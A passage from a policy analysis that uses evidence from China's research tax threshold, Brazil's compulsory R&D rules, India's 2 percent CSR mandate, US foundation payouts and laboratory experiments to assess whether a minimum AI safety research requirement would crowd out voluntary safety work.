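Many countries reward each extra dollar of research instead of setting a threshold. Chen and colleagues compared China's programme with a simplified version of the US credit, which refunds 20 percent of research spending above a company's previous level. They measured each policy's cost as the ratio of lost tax revenue to added real research. If no company relabels other spending as research, the credit costs far less, with a ratio of 0.15 against about 2.5 for the threshold, because it rewards only the increase, while the threshold cuts tax on a company's entire profit.

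Relabelling reverses the ranking of the two policies. Suppose a company raises its real research from $100 to $102, and the credit is worth 15 cents after tax for each dollar above $100. Without relabelling, the government pays 30 cents for $2 of extra research. If 24 percent of what the company reports is relabelled, it reports about $134, and the government pays a little over $5 for the same research. Most companies already do about as much research as they find profitable, so the credit adds little real research and mostly pays for relabelled spending. In the simulation, the credit's cost rose to 4.13 when companies relabelled as much as they did under the Chinese programme. The two policies cost the same when the relabelled share under the credit was just under 14 percent.

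This result depends on which companies have to be honest for the policy to work. Any company that does research can claim a credit, so auditors have to divide their time among all of them and are less likely to catch a dishonest one. Only companies that apply for certification can benefit from the threshold, so the authorities can examine them more closely.

The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Science and Technology's *Notice on high-tech enterprise accreditation and management in 2026* (2026) requires an applicant to submit a special audit of three years of research spending and explain any difference from its tax records. The accounting firm that does the audit must have more than 20 employees and a clean record for the past three years. Experts review the application, officials make random checks, and a company that lies loses its status and has to repay the tax it saved. These checks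 are better at verifying that a company spent the money than that the spending was for research.

In the simulations, a larger tax cut led to more real research, but it also attracted companies with poorer research opportunities and raised the relabelled share. With a 6 percent threshold, lowering the special tax rate from 21 to 10 percent increased that share by almost 10 percentage points.

### Brazil's compulsory research spending

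Brazil's rules are closer to a floor in one respect, because companies cannot opt out. Law 9,991 of July 2000 requires electricity companies to spend 1 percent of their net operating revenue on research and development. Companies that generate electricity only from renewables or cogeneration (producing power and useful heat together) are exempt, according to *PROPDI*, a policy summary by the International Energy Agency. Distribution companies have a lower research rate of 0.5 percent but must also spend on energy efficiency. Companies choose projects under rules set by the electricity regulator, ANEEL, which oversees the spending. A later revision lets companies count innovations closer to the market and adds ways to measure results.

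Brazil has included a research obligation in oil companies' contracts with the state since 1998, under the petroleum law of 1997, according to TB Petroleum's *Geological Studies*. The clause usually applies to fields productive enough to owe the government an additional payment called special participation, and it requires the operator to spend 1 percent of the field's gross revenue on research. TB Petroleum gives the same rate for production-sharing contracts, in which the company and the state divide the oil, and 0.5 percent for areas the state assigned to the oil company Petrobras under a separate arrangement.

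The contracts also limit who may do the research. In those from the early bidding rounds, at least half of the money must go to universities and other institutions accredited by the oil regulator, ANP, according to Mayer Brown's *Brazil Energy Journal* (2022). The company may spend the rest in its own Brazilian laboratories or at another Brazilian company. Contracts from the fourteenth round onwards reserve 30 to 40 percent for universities and similar institutions. ANP had accredited 1,040 research units in 188 institutions by 2023 (ANP, 2023). An ANP department approves the use of the money, then monitors the spending.

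Many kinds of spending count towards the requirement. The Brazilian Geological Service and Petrobras are using about R$200 million of the compulsory money for a scientific and cultural centre in Rio de Janeiro. About 56 percent of the projects that ANP authorised from 2017 to 2022 were in oil and gas exploration and production, according to a chart by the industry association IBP (2023). Companies have strong commercial reasons to do this kind of research anyway. In 2024 only 13.7 percent of the value of proposed projects was in the government's priority subjects, although ANP reports that the amount, R$1.9 billion, was about double the year before.

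### The missing baseline in Brazil

No published evaluation appears to credibly estimate what these companies would have spent without the rules. Evaluations of the electricity programme have examined its management and results. TCU, Brazil's federal audit court, reviewed the research policy under Law 9,991 and checked whether ANEEL had corrected the failings that its internal auditors had found. A well-managed programme could still pay for research that the companies had already planned.

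A simple before-and-after comparison of research spending would be misleading for Petrobras, the largest company involved. The obligation is a share of revenue, so it grows when oil prices rise or a large new field starts producing. If a field's annual revenue doubles from R$10 billion to R$20 billion, its operator must spend R$200 million on research instead of R$100 million. But a company with twice the revenue might have doubled its research anyway, particularly when it was learning to drill in deeper water.

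The rules also let a company replace its own research spending with the required spending. Suppose it plans to spend R$1 billion in its own laboratories and then has to spend R$800 million on research, half of it at universities. It can count R$400 million of its existing work and pay R$400 million to the universities. If it still spends R$1 billion in its own laboratories, total research spending rises by R$400 million. If it cuts that to R$600 million, the total stays at R$1 billion. The company complies in both cases, and the regulator sees the same R$800 million.

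ANP's list of aims doesn't settle whether the requirement adds to voluntary research spending. One aim is to increase and guarantee the budget of Petrobras's research centre. An increase would add spending from the start. A guarantee adds nothing in years when Petrobras would have paid for the work anyway, but it could add a lot when low profits would otherwise have led to cuts.

A convincing study would need Petrobras's total research spending, divided into internal and external work, for several years before 1998 and for the years after. It would also need to separate compulsory from voluntary spending and use one definition of research throughout. Researchers could compare operators whose fields were just productive enough to trigger the obligation with others whose fields fell just short. For electricity, they could compare companies that the law covers with those it exempts, though a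 company that runs only wind farms has different research needs from one that burns gas. The official figures on compulsory spending cannot replace any of this, because they leave out whatever research a company did before the obligation began.

### When the regulator cannot tell what counts

The Chinese authorities could usually confirm that a company had spent the money, but not what the money was spent on. A regulator enforcing a minimum level of safety research would have the same difficulty. Usage records can show that a developer ran 10,000 chips for a week, but not whether they were used for safety research.

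The method that exposed relabelling in China would work less well for AI safety research. In China, a drop in travel and office costs looked suspicious because more research should not cause it. But an AI developer has a limited number of chips, so its records may show the same drop in capability research whether it moves chips to real safety experiments or only relabels existing experiments. To tell the difference, an auditor would have to compare individual projects with what the developer was doing before the rule.

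The 24.2 percent estimate is also not a forecast for AI developers. Suppose a developer uses 4.2 percent of its computing power for safety research, then reports 5 percent to meet a new floor. If 24.2 percent of the reported amount were relabelled work, its real safety share would fall to 3.8 percent. The Chinese companies relabelled a great deal and still did more real research, partly because the research raised their later profits, but much safety research brings no such return.

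A compulsory floor would also remove the option of staying below the threshold and paying the ordinary tax rate, which many Chinese companies took. The companies that joined had better research opportunities, on average, than those that stayed out, and among those that joined, the ones with the poorest opportunities relabelled the most. A floor would force the least willing developers to take part, so relabelling could be worse than in China, especially if narrowly missing the floor brought a large penalty. In the Chinese model, overstating research by a little is easy, but the cost rises steeply as the overstatement grows. Most cheating would therefore come from developers just below the floor, while those far below it would have to do at least some real research.

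The small number of developers would make auditing easier, however. China's threshold could outperform a credit because auditors could concentrate on fewer companies, and a safety regulator would have about five to audit. Its specialists could read the code and results of the largest projects at each one, which no tax office could do for thousands of manufacturers.

Brazil's oil contracts avoid part of the problem by specifying who does the research. A regulator can verify that a university received R$400 million more easily than it can judge whether an oil company's internal project counts as research. Donations of computing power to nonprofits, which the AI Futures Project's plan allows, are also easier to verify. But the regulator would still need each developer's earlier record to tell whether the donated computing power was taken from its own safety team.

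## Minimum giving by Indian companies and US foundations

India provides a direct test of how companies respond to a legal minimum they already exceed. In 2014 it became the first large economy to require companies to spend a minimum share of their profits on social causes, and some Indian companies had been spending more than that for years. Total spending rose, but those companies cut back. It is harder to establish how much of their cut the law caused.

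### The 2 percent rule

*The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2016) describes Section 135 of the Companies Act 2013, which took effect on April 1, 2014. The section covers every company operating in India that passes any one of three thresholds: a net worth of 5 billion rupees (about $77 million), annual sales of 10 billion rupees (about $154 million) or a net profit of 50 million rupees (about $770,000). The profit threshold matters most, because nearly every company that passes one of the others passes it too. A covered company is supposed to spend at least 2 percent of its average pre-tax profit over the previous three years on corporate social responsibility (CSR). If it earned 80 million, 100 million and 120 million rupees before tax in those years, it should spend at least 2 million.

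Education, health, poverty relief and environmental projects qualify. Companies cannot count spending in the normal course of business, on their own employees or outside India. The board must set up a committee with at least one independent director to plan and monitor the spending.

At first, a company could either spend the 2 percent or explain in its annual report why it had not. A company that did neither risked a fine of 10,000 rupees (about $150) plus 1,000 rupees for each further day. Dharmapala and Khanna read the first-year reports of 53 large companies and found that about a third had spent the full 2 percent. Nearly all the others explained why they had not, often saying that the rule was new and they had struggled to find good causes in time.

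A 2019 amendment tightened the rule by making companies transfer unspent money to a government fund, according to *Regulation-induced CSR* (Chhaochharia, Sen and Xu, 2022). The finance minister also announced that non-compliance would be a crime, but reversed this about five weeks later. The studies below mostly cover the years before these changes, so they measure the effect of a rule with almost no enforcement. Weak enforcement let companies that spent less than 2 percent continue to do so, but it gave companies that spent more no extra reason to cut back.

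### Low spenders rose and high spenders fell

India's securities regulator had required the 100 largest listed companies to disclose their CSR spending a year before the law took effect. Dharmapala and Khanna found usable figures from both before and after the law for 55 of them. The 45 companies that had spent less than 2 percent of profit raised their average spending from about 0.8 to 1.5 percent. The ten that had spent 2 percent or more cut theirs from about 2.7 to 2.2 percent.

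Those ten companies had accounted for more than half of the group's spending. They cut their spending by 3.4 billion rupees while the other 45 added 8.5 billion, so the cuts cancelled 40 percent of the increase. Total spending rose by about 16 percent, from 30.6 billion to 35.6 billion rupees, but would have risen by 28 percent if the ten had kept spending the same amount. However, the result for the ten is based on very few companies. When Dharmapala and Khanna adjusted for changes in profit, they had data for only eight, and the fall was only marginally significant.

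Rajgopal and Tantri (2023), in *Does a Government Mandate Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility?*, studied a longer period, about five years on each side of the law, and also found that companies that had been spending voluntarily cut back. According to Tantri's *How a Mandate Shrunk India Inc's Voluntary Philanthropy* (2023), average spending rose from 0.7 to 2.2 percent of profit among companies that had spent less than 2 percent, and fell from 10.8 to 3.6 percent among those that had spent more.

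To separate the law's effect from other changes, Rajgopal and Tantri compared high spenders that the law covered with high spenders too small to be covered. Relative to the exempt companies, the covered ones cut CSR spending by about 7.9 million rupees each, or 30 percent of their earlier average. They also increased advertising spending by about 25 percent, which roughly equalled what they saved on CSR.

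The average high spender still gave well over 2 percent after the law. These figures therefore describe a partial ceiling effect at most.

The broadest study, *Incentives for corporate social responsibility in India* (Bansal, Khanna and Sydlowski, 2021), used data on 39,736 companies. It compared covered companies with exempt ones before and after the law, and companies just above the thresholds with those just below. The law made companies more likely to report CSR spending, but in its first two years covered companies spent only about 1 percent of their profits on it on average, half the official minimum.

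Cramer, Gadenne and Pinardon-Touati (2025), in *When Private Firms Provide Public Goods*, found a higher average of 2.3 percent among covered companies by 2019. Their data represent large companies better and run for longer. Both differences should raise the figure, because smaller companies complied less and compliance improved with time.

### What happened to the total

Total spending rose in every set of data, but by very different amounts.

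| Study | Companies | Change in total CSR spending | Part of later spending above the earlier total, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dharmapala and Khanna | 55 of the 100 largest | Up by about a sixth | 14 |
| Tantri | Companies studied with Rajgopal | Up 82 percent | 45 |
| Chhaochharia and colleagues | Companies large enough for the law to cover | About tripled | 67 |
| Cramer and colleagues | All companies in a national accounts database | About tripled | 67 |

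*The last column is calculated from the change in the total.*

Giving rose least among the very largest companies, which already gave a lot. Chhaochharia and colleagues found that about 60 percent of the companies in their sample spent essentially nothing before the law, and fewer than 20 percent spent nothing after it.

The last column would measure how much spending the law added only if spending would otherwise have stayed flat. Exempt companies give a better estimate of what would have happened without the law. Cramer and colleagues found that these companies' CSR spending stayed at roughly the same share of profits. Relative to them, covered companies raised their share by 1 percentage point in the first year and by nearly 1.5 points by the end of the period. If 1.5 of the final 2.3 points came from the law, about two thirds of the covered companies' spending was new.

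Another calculation gives a similar answer. *Why comply with an unenforced policy?* (2020), a review of the early evidence, cites an estimate by Bansal and colleagues that the law added 72 billion rupees in its first year. It also reports official figures of about 101 billion for total spending, which would make about 70 percent of the spending new. The two sources may not cover exactly the same companies, but only a large mismatch would turn the increase into a fall.

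Columbia Business School's *What Happens When CSR Is Mandated?* (2022), a summary of Rajgopal and Tantri's research, reports that the law reduced total CSR spending. But the only figure it gives is a 33 percent decline among companies that had been high spenders, and Tantri's own account reports an 82 percent rise in overall spending. The summary seems to have presented the decline among high spenders as a decline in total spending.

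Total CSR spending could have fallen if the high spenders had earned a larger share of all profits. If Tantri's averages apply to every rupee of profit, low spenders add 1.5 points and high spenders cut 7.2, so the total falls when high spenders earn more than about 17 percent of profits. If the law caused high spenders to cut only 30 percent, or about 3.2 points, that threshold rises to about 32 percent. India had thousands of companies with little or no CSR spending, so the high spenders' share was probably far below either figure. With five frontier AI developers, the one with the highest safety share could easily have a third of the industry's computing power.

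### Whether the leaders would have fallen anyway

A company that spends an unusually large amount in one year will probably spend less in the next. For example, a company that normally gives 1.5 percent of its profits might give 4 percent in the year it builds a hospital. A researcher who classifies companies by that year's spending will count it as a leader, then see its spending drop when the hospital is finished. Because of this pattern, called regression to the mean, the leaders' spending would fall even if the law had no effect on them.

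Dharmapala and Khanna looked for a drift back towards the average among the 45 large companies that had started below 2 percent. The average for the whole sample was a little over 1 percent before the law, so drift alone should have led those between 1 and 2 percent to cut their spending. They raised it by about 0.4 percentage points instead.

This shows that the law raised spending among companies below 2 percent, but it is weak evidence about the ten leaders, which could have been returning to their normal levels after a generous year. The distribution of spending is more persuasive. Spending was widely spread in the year before the law, then spiked at 2 percent. Companies seemed to move there from both sides, and random drift would not make them stop at the legal minimum.

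Chhaochharia and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the leaders. They found that companies in the top tenth of contributors in 2012–13 kept spending more than 2 percent after the law. Spending by the very highest contributors did seem to drop, but they attribute this to how they chose the group. They saw the same pattern when they chose the top tenth from the year before. Staying above 2 percent does not rule out a ceiling effect, however, since a company could have cut its spending from 5 to 3 percent and still been above 2 percent.

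The exempt companies in Rajgopal and Tantri's study help separate drift from the law's effect. An exempt company that had just paid for a hospital would also cut back afterwards, so subtracting the change among exempt high spenders should remove ordinary drift. Without that adjustment, spending fell by two thirds, from 10.8 to 3.6 percent of profit, and an earlier version of the study reported a 67 percent decline among voluntary spenders, according to Columbia Business School. The comparison with exempt companies reduces the decline to about 30 percent. The two figures use different measures of spending, but much of the raw fall clearly also happened at companies the law did not cover.

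Part of the raw fall may also come from changes in profits rather than in giving. A company that gives 5 million rupees in a year when it earns only 40 million is giving 12.5 percent of its profits. If profits recover to 200 million and it gives the same amount, its share falls to 2.5 percent. The comparison in rupees avoids this problem, and one based on company assets shows a similar relative fall of about 33 percent.

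Exempt companies are still an imperfect control group. They are smaller by definition, and if covered companies had been further above their normal level, their giving would have drifted down more even without the law, making the 30 percent figure too high. The figure could also be too low, because exempt companies heard the same public debate about 2 percent and some may have begun to treat it as the right amount. In that case the law lowered their giving too.

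Later data from the largest companies also count against a hard ceiling. *Why comply with an unenforced policy?* reports that the share of the top 100 listed companies spending exactly 2 percent rose from 5 to 20 percent between 2014–15 and 2017–18. But the share spending less fell from 62 to 33 percent, so the share spending more rose from 33 to 47 percent. Some of these companies may have been making up earlier shortfalls, as several had promised to do, or leaving a small safety margin. Cramer and colleagues used a stricter cut-off and found that 19.5 percent of companies averaged more than 2.5 percent over the first five years. The law probably caused some leaders to cut back, but the best estimate of the cut is closer to a third of their spending than to two thirds, and many companies kept giving more than required.

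### Why a minimum might pull leaders down

Giving can improve a company's reputation because it is expensive and optional. Dharmapala and Khanna imagine a good company that gives 4 percent of its profits while its less scrupulous competitors give nothing. When the law makes the competitors give 2 percent, the good company might have to give 8 percent to stand out as clearly as before. It may decide that this costs too much and give 2 percent like everyone else. An Indian executive told a reporter that "charitable giving used to be a big reputation builder for us".

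If lost reputation explains the cuts, the former high spenders should have looked for another way to impress customers. Consistent with this, Rajgopal and Tantri found that these companies advertised more, published less about their CSR work, and used fewer words suggesting virtue or good products when they described it. Their return on assets also fell by about 8 percent of its earlier level. If the extra giving had merely wasted shareholders' money, cutting it should have raised profits, other things being equal.

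Dharmapala and Khanna found the opposite change among covered companies as a whole, which became about 2 percentage points less likely to advertise at all. The two findings are compatible because giving and advertising serve partly the same purpose. A company that had never given could now use its compulsory projects as publicity and save on advertising, while a company that no longer stood out as a generous giver had to buy attention elsewhere.

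One psychological explanation is anchoring, in which people choosing a number tend to stay close to one they have just seen, even if it is arbitrary. A board that once asked what a project needed might now start from 2 percent and ask how much more it could justify to shareholders.

*Is 2% the Solution?* (Desai, Pingali and Tripathy, 2015) reports two experiments at the Indian Institute of Management in Ahmedabad on how a required minimum affects giving. In the first, 83 students earned money by answering ten mathematics questions and then decided how much to give to a charity of their choice. One group could give any amount, while the other had to give at least 5 percent. The students with no minimum gave 38.5 percent of their earnings on average, and those with a minimum gave 24.9 percent.

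The drop of almost 14 percentage points is larger than the compulsory 5 percent, so the students did more than subtract the required gift from what they would have given. But the design could hardly have shown a benefit, because the smallest gift without a minimum was already 4 percent of earnings, and there was almost nobody whose giving the minimum could raise. Most Indian companies, by contrast, were below the legal minimum, and many gave nothing.

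The participants in the second experiment were middle and senior executives with an average of 18 years' experience, all from companies that already did CSR work. Each read a company's accounts and decided how much it should spend on improving schools for poor children. Some were told that the project needed 500 million rupees, and others that it needed 2.5 billion. Some were also told about the 2 percent minimum, and these executives committed less. The rest adjusted their contribution to the size of the project, which suggests that the executives who knew of the minimum had started from the legal figure instead of the need. The participants were not spending real money, and in a classroom they did not have to consider competitors or customers.

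Some companies may have reported less social and environmental spending after the Act only because it defined such spending more narrowly than they had. Chhaochharia and colleagues give the example of measures to reduce a company's own pollution, which the Act excludes because they relate directly to the company's business. The accounting data they use for the years before the Act also include political donations, which the Act excludes. If a company had spent 3 percent of its profits by its own definition and a third of that did not qualify, it could report 2 percent after the Act without changing what it spent.

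This would create a false ceiling effect in any study that used the company's own definition before the law and the legal one afterwards. Comparing these companies with exempt ones would not remove the error, because exempt companies had no reason to adopt the legal definition. The definition may also have caused real cuts. Another executive quoted by Columbia Business School said that boards now ask of a project "does it count as CSR". A company might drop a useful project that did not count to pay for one that did. Separating real cuts from the change in definition would require data on each company's spending on the excluded activities before and after the law, which none of these studies reports.

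The law may also have weakened companies' influence on each other's giving. Bansal and colleagues found that before the law, a company gave more when its peers did, and that this effect shrank once the law set a standard. They interpret the change as a loss of intrinsic motivation. It could also mean that companies had looked to their peers to judge a reasonable amount, and the law now gave them one. Under either explanation, a minimum safety requirement could similarly weaken the "Race to the Top" between AI developers by making each company's example less influential.

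Company data best support the lost-reputation explanation, because neither anchoring nor a narrower definition explains why the leaders advertised more. Anchoring has experimental support and would help explain why companies' giving clustered at exactly 2 percent. All three could operate at once.

### Whether the money did any good

Companies might have met the minimum by overstating their spending, particularly since nobody had to audit it. Chhaochharia and colleagues tested this with records from Indian elementary schools. They compared changes in enrolment with changes in companies' spending on education, among districts in the same state with a similar mix of urban and rural population. Each additional million rupees (about $15,000) was associated with one more year of schooling for 138 children. That is about 7,200 rupees per child, less than half of what state governments typically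 spent.

Districts that received more company money might have been getting richer anyway, so Chhaochharia and colleagues also compared districts whose local companies had earned high profits several years before the law with other districts. Enrolment in the high-profit districts began to rise relative to the others only when the law took effect. Nearly all of the gain was in private schools without state support, so government spending is an unlikely cause. Some companies may still have cheated, but these results would be very hard to explain if most of the reported money had been fictitious.

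*Beyond disclosure* examines independent ratings of the social and environmental performance of 238 companies in 32 countries between 2010 and 2018. After the law, ratings rose for Indian companies compared with similar companies abroad, both for actual results and for written policies. The study also found that the benefits depended on how seriously companies took the law.

Almost 95 percent of the Indian companies in this study had spent less than 2 percent before the law. Of these, 87 percent increased their spending afterwards, though only 29 percent reached the minimum. Ratings improved strongly among companies that spent more, but much less when the money went to political causes or to family trusts that outsiders could not easily examine. A strong improvement also required a CSR committee with mostly independent directors, an independent chair and a member with relevant expertise.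 A third of the companies met at least two of these conditions, and 43 percent met none.

Companies chose their own committees, so those that appointed experts might have improved anyway. The findings therefore can't prove that better committees cause better results. They do show that companies reporting similar compliance can achieve very different results.

### The 5 percent payout of US foundations

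A private foundation in the United States is usually a charity that one family or company has endowed with a large sum. It invests the money and makes grants from the returns. Since 1969, federal tax law has required these foundations to distribute a minimum amount each year, now about 5 percent of the average value of their investments. Grants and the reasonable costs of running the grant programme count towards the minimum, but the cost of managing the investments does not. A foundation pays a tax on any shortfall and can carry any excess forward for five years.

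Critics say that foundations have come to treat the 5 percent minimum as a maximum. Large, long-established foundations tend to pay out only a little more than 5 percent in an ordinary year. The carry-forward encourages this, because a foundation that pays 6 percent one year can pay 4 percent the next and still comply. Trustees can also treat meeting the legal minimum as proof that they are giving enough. But many small foundations pay out much more than 5 percent, often because a living donor adds money each year and gives most of it away.

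Another explanation for the clustering is that most large foundations want to last forever. If investments return 7.5 percent a year and inflation is 2.5 percent, a foundation can spend about 5 percent a year without shrinking in real terms. Trustees might therefore choose the same number even without the tax rule. US universities, which generally have no such minimum, often spend between 4 and 5 percent of their endowments a year. This suggests that the wish to preserve capital can keep payouts near 5 percent without a legal minimum, although universities can also rely on tuition fees and new donations.

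If a foundation pays out 5.2 percent, the law could have raised its payout from 3 percent, lowered it from 7, or had no effect. A cleaner test would compare it with similar foundations not subject to the rule, but the rule covers almost all grant-making foundations. Comparing payouts before and after a change in the rule is not much better. Until 1981, a foundation had to distribute its investment income if that came to more than the percentage minimum. Congress then removed this requirement, so foundations with high interest income could pay out less. A fall in payouts afterward would be consistent with leaders dropping to a lower minimum, as some Chinese companies seem to have done when the government reduced their research threshold. But inflation and interest rates were also falling in the early 1980s, which changed how much a foundation could safely spend.

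### How far giving resembles safety research

Companies give to charity and do safety research partly for their reputation. If the law required every AI developer to do a visible amount of safety research, a developer known for that work could stand out less. It might then spend less on research and more on publicity, as the leading Indian corporate donors did with their giving.

However, some safety research pays for itself, whereas investors evidently expected little return from India's compulsory giving. When India first announced its rule in August 2010, share prices of companies just above the profit threshold fell by about 3 percent relative to those just below, according to Dharmapala and Khanna, though the estimate is imprecise. A ceiling effect should therefore be smaller for safety research with commercial value than it was for Indian philanthropy, but exploratory research is closer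 to charity and so more susceptible to it.

The same commercial value makes it harder to ensure that required safety research adds to what companies would do voluntarily. India excluded spending in the normal course of business, so a company could not meet the minimum with work it had to do anyway. A similar exclusion would be harder to define for safety research, because so much of it also improves the product.

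The Indian requirement is also smaller. Two percent of profit is a minor expense for most companies, and they can meet the requirement by donating to a charity. A floor of 25 percent of all computing power would take chips from an AI developer's main business. An Indian company that gave 4 percent of its profits might have kept doing so out of habit, because the extra 2 percent was too small to argue about. At an AI developer, other teams would want any computing power set aside above the floor.

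## Laboratory experiments with imposed minimum contributions

Data from Indian companies can't fully separate the reasons generous donors cut back, because the law changed several things at once. In a laboratory, an economist can impose a minimum on some choices and keep everything else the same. Economists have used such experiments to study two reasons. People may contribute less to a shared good because others now supply more of it, or because they dislike being controlled.

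### Substitution in a shared good

Suppose a listener would give $10 to a public radio station, but the government first taxes her $6 and gives it to the station. If she cares only about how much the station receives and how much she has left, she will add $4, and the station will still get $10. She chose $10 when she could have given $6 or $15, and the tax gives her no reason to change her mind.

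Economists call this result neutrality. Warr (1983) proved a version of it in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income*. If the government takes a dollar from one contributor and gives it to another, the total supply of the public good stays the same, even if the two have different preferences. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, showed that this holds in a more general model for small transfers among people who already contribute. *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* tested the prediction by moving money between members of experimental groups. Total contributions did not change, although individuals adjusted by less than the theory predicts.

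Under neutrality, a safety floor below what a developer would do voluntarily doesn't directly change how much it does. A developer that would do 10 units of safety research and has to do 6 still does 10. But if the floor makes its rivals do more, and their research produces knowledge that everyone can use, the developer may cut back its own.

In an invented example, two developers each have 100 units of computing power. The careful one wants the two companies' total safety research to equal 20 percent of the sum of its own computing power and its rival's safety research. A developer with standard economic preferences would behave this way if it cared about the total amount of safety research and not about who does it.

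> own safety research = 20 percent × (100 + rival's safety research) − rival's safety research

If the rival does 5 units of safety research, the careful developer does 16, for a total of 21. A floor of 10 percent raises the rival to 10 units, and the careful developer cuts its own research to 12, so the total rises by only 1. This is a ceiling effect, even though the careful developer is still above the floor and neither resents the law nor cares about its reputation. It cuts 4 units rather than 5 because the rival's extra research makes it better off, and it spends a fifth of that gain on safety.

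Full neutrality, where a required minimum leaves total research unchanged, depends on conditions that AI developers meet only in part. The minimum must be below what a company would do anyway. In this example, the total rises only because the rival was below the minimum and had to increase its research. A developer must also be able to use its rivals' results, so research they keep secret cannot replace its own.

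Neutrality also fails if a developer benefits privately from doing the work itself. A developer may gain more from an experiment that exposes a flaw in its own model than from a rival's paper about a different model, and its researchers will know how to run the next experiment. Pride has a similar effect. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, assumed that people value their own gifts more than equal gifts from other people or the government, a motive known as warm glow. Under this assumption, forced giving crowds out only part of voluntary giving.

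Developers also have to guess what their rivals will do. Barbieri and Malueg analysed contributors who know their own circumstances but not each other's, and found that a dollar of government provision can displace less than, exactly, or more than a dollar of private giving.

### A test of forced giving

In *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis* (1993), Andreoni designed a game in which neutrality should hold exactly. The 108 participants, all economics students, played in groups of three. Each had seven tokens per round and decided how many to put into a group fund. A table showed the payoff for every combination of choices. If all three put in three tokens, each earned 61 cents and nobody could earn more by changing only their own choice. If all three put in six, each earned $1.09, but any one of them could earn more by putting in less.

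Some students faced a "tax" that put two of their tokens into the fund automatically, leaving them to decide about the other five. If the tax replaced voluntary giving token for token, a student who would have put in three tokens would add only one. The students played 20 rounds, and Andreoni reshuffled the groups after every four.

Students contributed 2.78 tokens on average without the tax and 3.35 with it, including the two compulsory tokens. The two forced tokens raised the average by only 0.57, so 71.5 percent of the forced contribution replaced voluntary giving. In the last round of each four-round game, when students would not play with the same partners again, the figure was 84 percent.

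Part of the increase was automatic, because some students without the tax put in fewer than two tokens. Raising those choices to two would have increased the average by about 0.25 tokens. The remaining 0.32 came from more generous choices. Students with the tax put in four or more tokens 39 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for those without it.

Andreoni suggests that the tax protected generous students from exploitation, since each knew that the other two had to put in at least two tokens. A developer that holds back on safety research for fear of its rivals might react the same way to a minimum that applied to all of them. In another version, students saw the original payment table with some choices ruled out and were told to invest at least two tokens. They put in the same average of 3.35, so the result did not depend on calling the contribution a tax or shrinking the table.

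The experiment left out most of the reasons people give to real causes. Andreoni cites studies of real charities in which government money crowded out only 5 to 28 percent of private giving. But in another laboratory experiment, *An Experimental Test of the Public Goods Crowding Out Hypothesis when Taxation Is Endogenous*, Sutter and Weck-Hannemann repeated Andreoni's conditions and found almost complete crowding out when the experimenters imposed the tax.

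### Low and high minimums

In Andreoni's game, a contributed token earns its owner less when the other players contribute more. Later experiments removed this reason to cut back. In *Is there a hidden cost of imposing a minimum contribution level*, Kocher, Martinsson and colleagues (2016) put 144 participants at a Beijing university in groups of four and gave each person 20 tokens. Each token in the group fund paid 0.6 tokens to every member, including its contributor. For each token contributed, the contributor therefore lost 0.4 tokens and the group as a whole gained 1.4, regardless of what the others contributed.

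Every participant made one choice without a minimum and another with a minimum of either 2 or 7 tokens. The minimum of 2 barely raised the average contribution, from 7.58 to 7.69 tokens. People who had freely given more than 2 cut their contributions from 10.76 to 9.10, which offset almost all of the increase among the rest. The minimum of 7 raised the average from 8.44 to 10.92, and people who had freely given more than 7 made a small, statistically insignificant cut, from 12.40 to 12.00.

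Regression to the mean may exaggerate both the cuts and the increases in these group averages. Participants who had given 2 or fewer without the minimum gave 4.50 with it, far more than required, which is what random variation would produce. The averages across all participants are more reliable because they don't depend on sorting people by an earlier choice.

Abraham, Glejtková and Krčál (2025), in *The hidden costs of imposing minimum contributions to a global public good*, tested minimum contributions to a real cause. Each of 309 participants in the Czech city of Brno divided 1,000 koruna (about €40) between themselves and a charity that buys and retires European carbon permits. They chose first with no minimum, then with minimums of 10 and 30 percent. Each participant had a one in ten chance of having their decision carried out. They knew that two other participants would see their photograph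 and contribution, so reputation mattered.

The 10 percent minimum reduced average giving from 344 to 320 koruna, while the 30 percent minimum raised it to 411. Substitution probably doesn't explain the drop, because the gifts of two other participants make no noticeable difference to the climate.

A simple benchmark for comparing these experiments is the average contribution that would result if everyone below the minimum moved up exactly to it and nobody else changed. If the actual average is lower, cuts by people who had been giving more than the minimum outweighed any extra giving.

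| Experiment | Minimum | Average without it | Benchmark | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kocher and colleagues, imposed | 10 | 37.9 | 40.4 | 38.5 |
| Kocher and colleagues, chosen by a group member | 10 | 32.9 | 35.3 | 34.2 |
| Abraham and colleagues | 10 | 34.4 | 35.5 | 32.0 |
| Andreoni | 29 | 39.7 | 43.3 | 47.9 |
| Abraham and colleagues | 30 | 34.4 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| Kocher and colleagues, imposed | 35 | 42.2 | 50.7 | 54.6 |
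| Kocher and colleagues, chosen by a group member | 35 | 31.4 | 44.7 | 50.9 |

*Percent of each person's tokens or money. The benchmarks are calculated from the published results.*

All three minimums of 10 percent produced less than the benchmark, and in Brno the average fell below what people had given freely. Three of the four higher minimums produced more than the benchmark, and the fourth came close. The gaps at 10 percent are only 1 to 4 percentage points, so each is weak evidence on its own, but all three are in the same direction.

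According to Abraham and colleagues, imposed minimums at similar levels (25 or 30 percent) slightly raised total contributions in two earlier experiments, one of them reported in Martinsson and Persson's *Public Goods and Minimum Provision Levels* (2019). In *Mandatory minimum contributions, heterogeneous endowments and voluntary public-good provision*, some players received more money than others. Minimums seemed to act as a norm and could raise average contributions, especially when richer players had to give a larger share. The equivalent of that rule for AI would be a higher minimum safety requirement for larger developers.

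### Why generous people gave less

One explanation is that people treat the minimum as a sign of what is normal. A minimum of 10 percent is far below what the average participant gave voluntarily, so it may suggest to generous people that they are giving too much. A minimum of 35 percent is close to or above that average, so it gives no such impression. Kocher and colleagues consider this kind of reference point a possible explanation, but note that contributions did not cluster at the minimum. Generous people reduced their contributions gradually.

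The Brno participants also predicted what the other two members of their group would give. When the experimenters imposed the 10 percent minimum, those who had freely given more than that expected the others' average to fall by about a fifth, from 420 to 333 koruna, but average giving among all participants under the imposed minimum fell by less than 4 percent. Generous people may have cut back because they wrongly expected others to do so, although they may instead have predicted others' behaviour from their own. Abraham and colleagues suggest telling people what others really give when a minimum takes effect. Publishing each developer's exact safety share would provide the same information under a minimum safety requirement.

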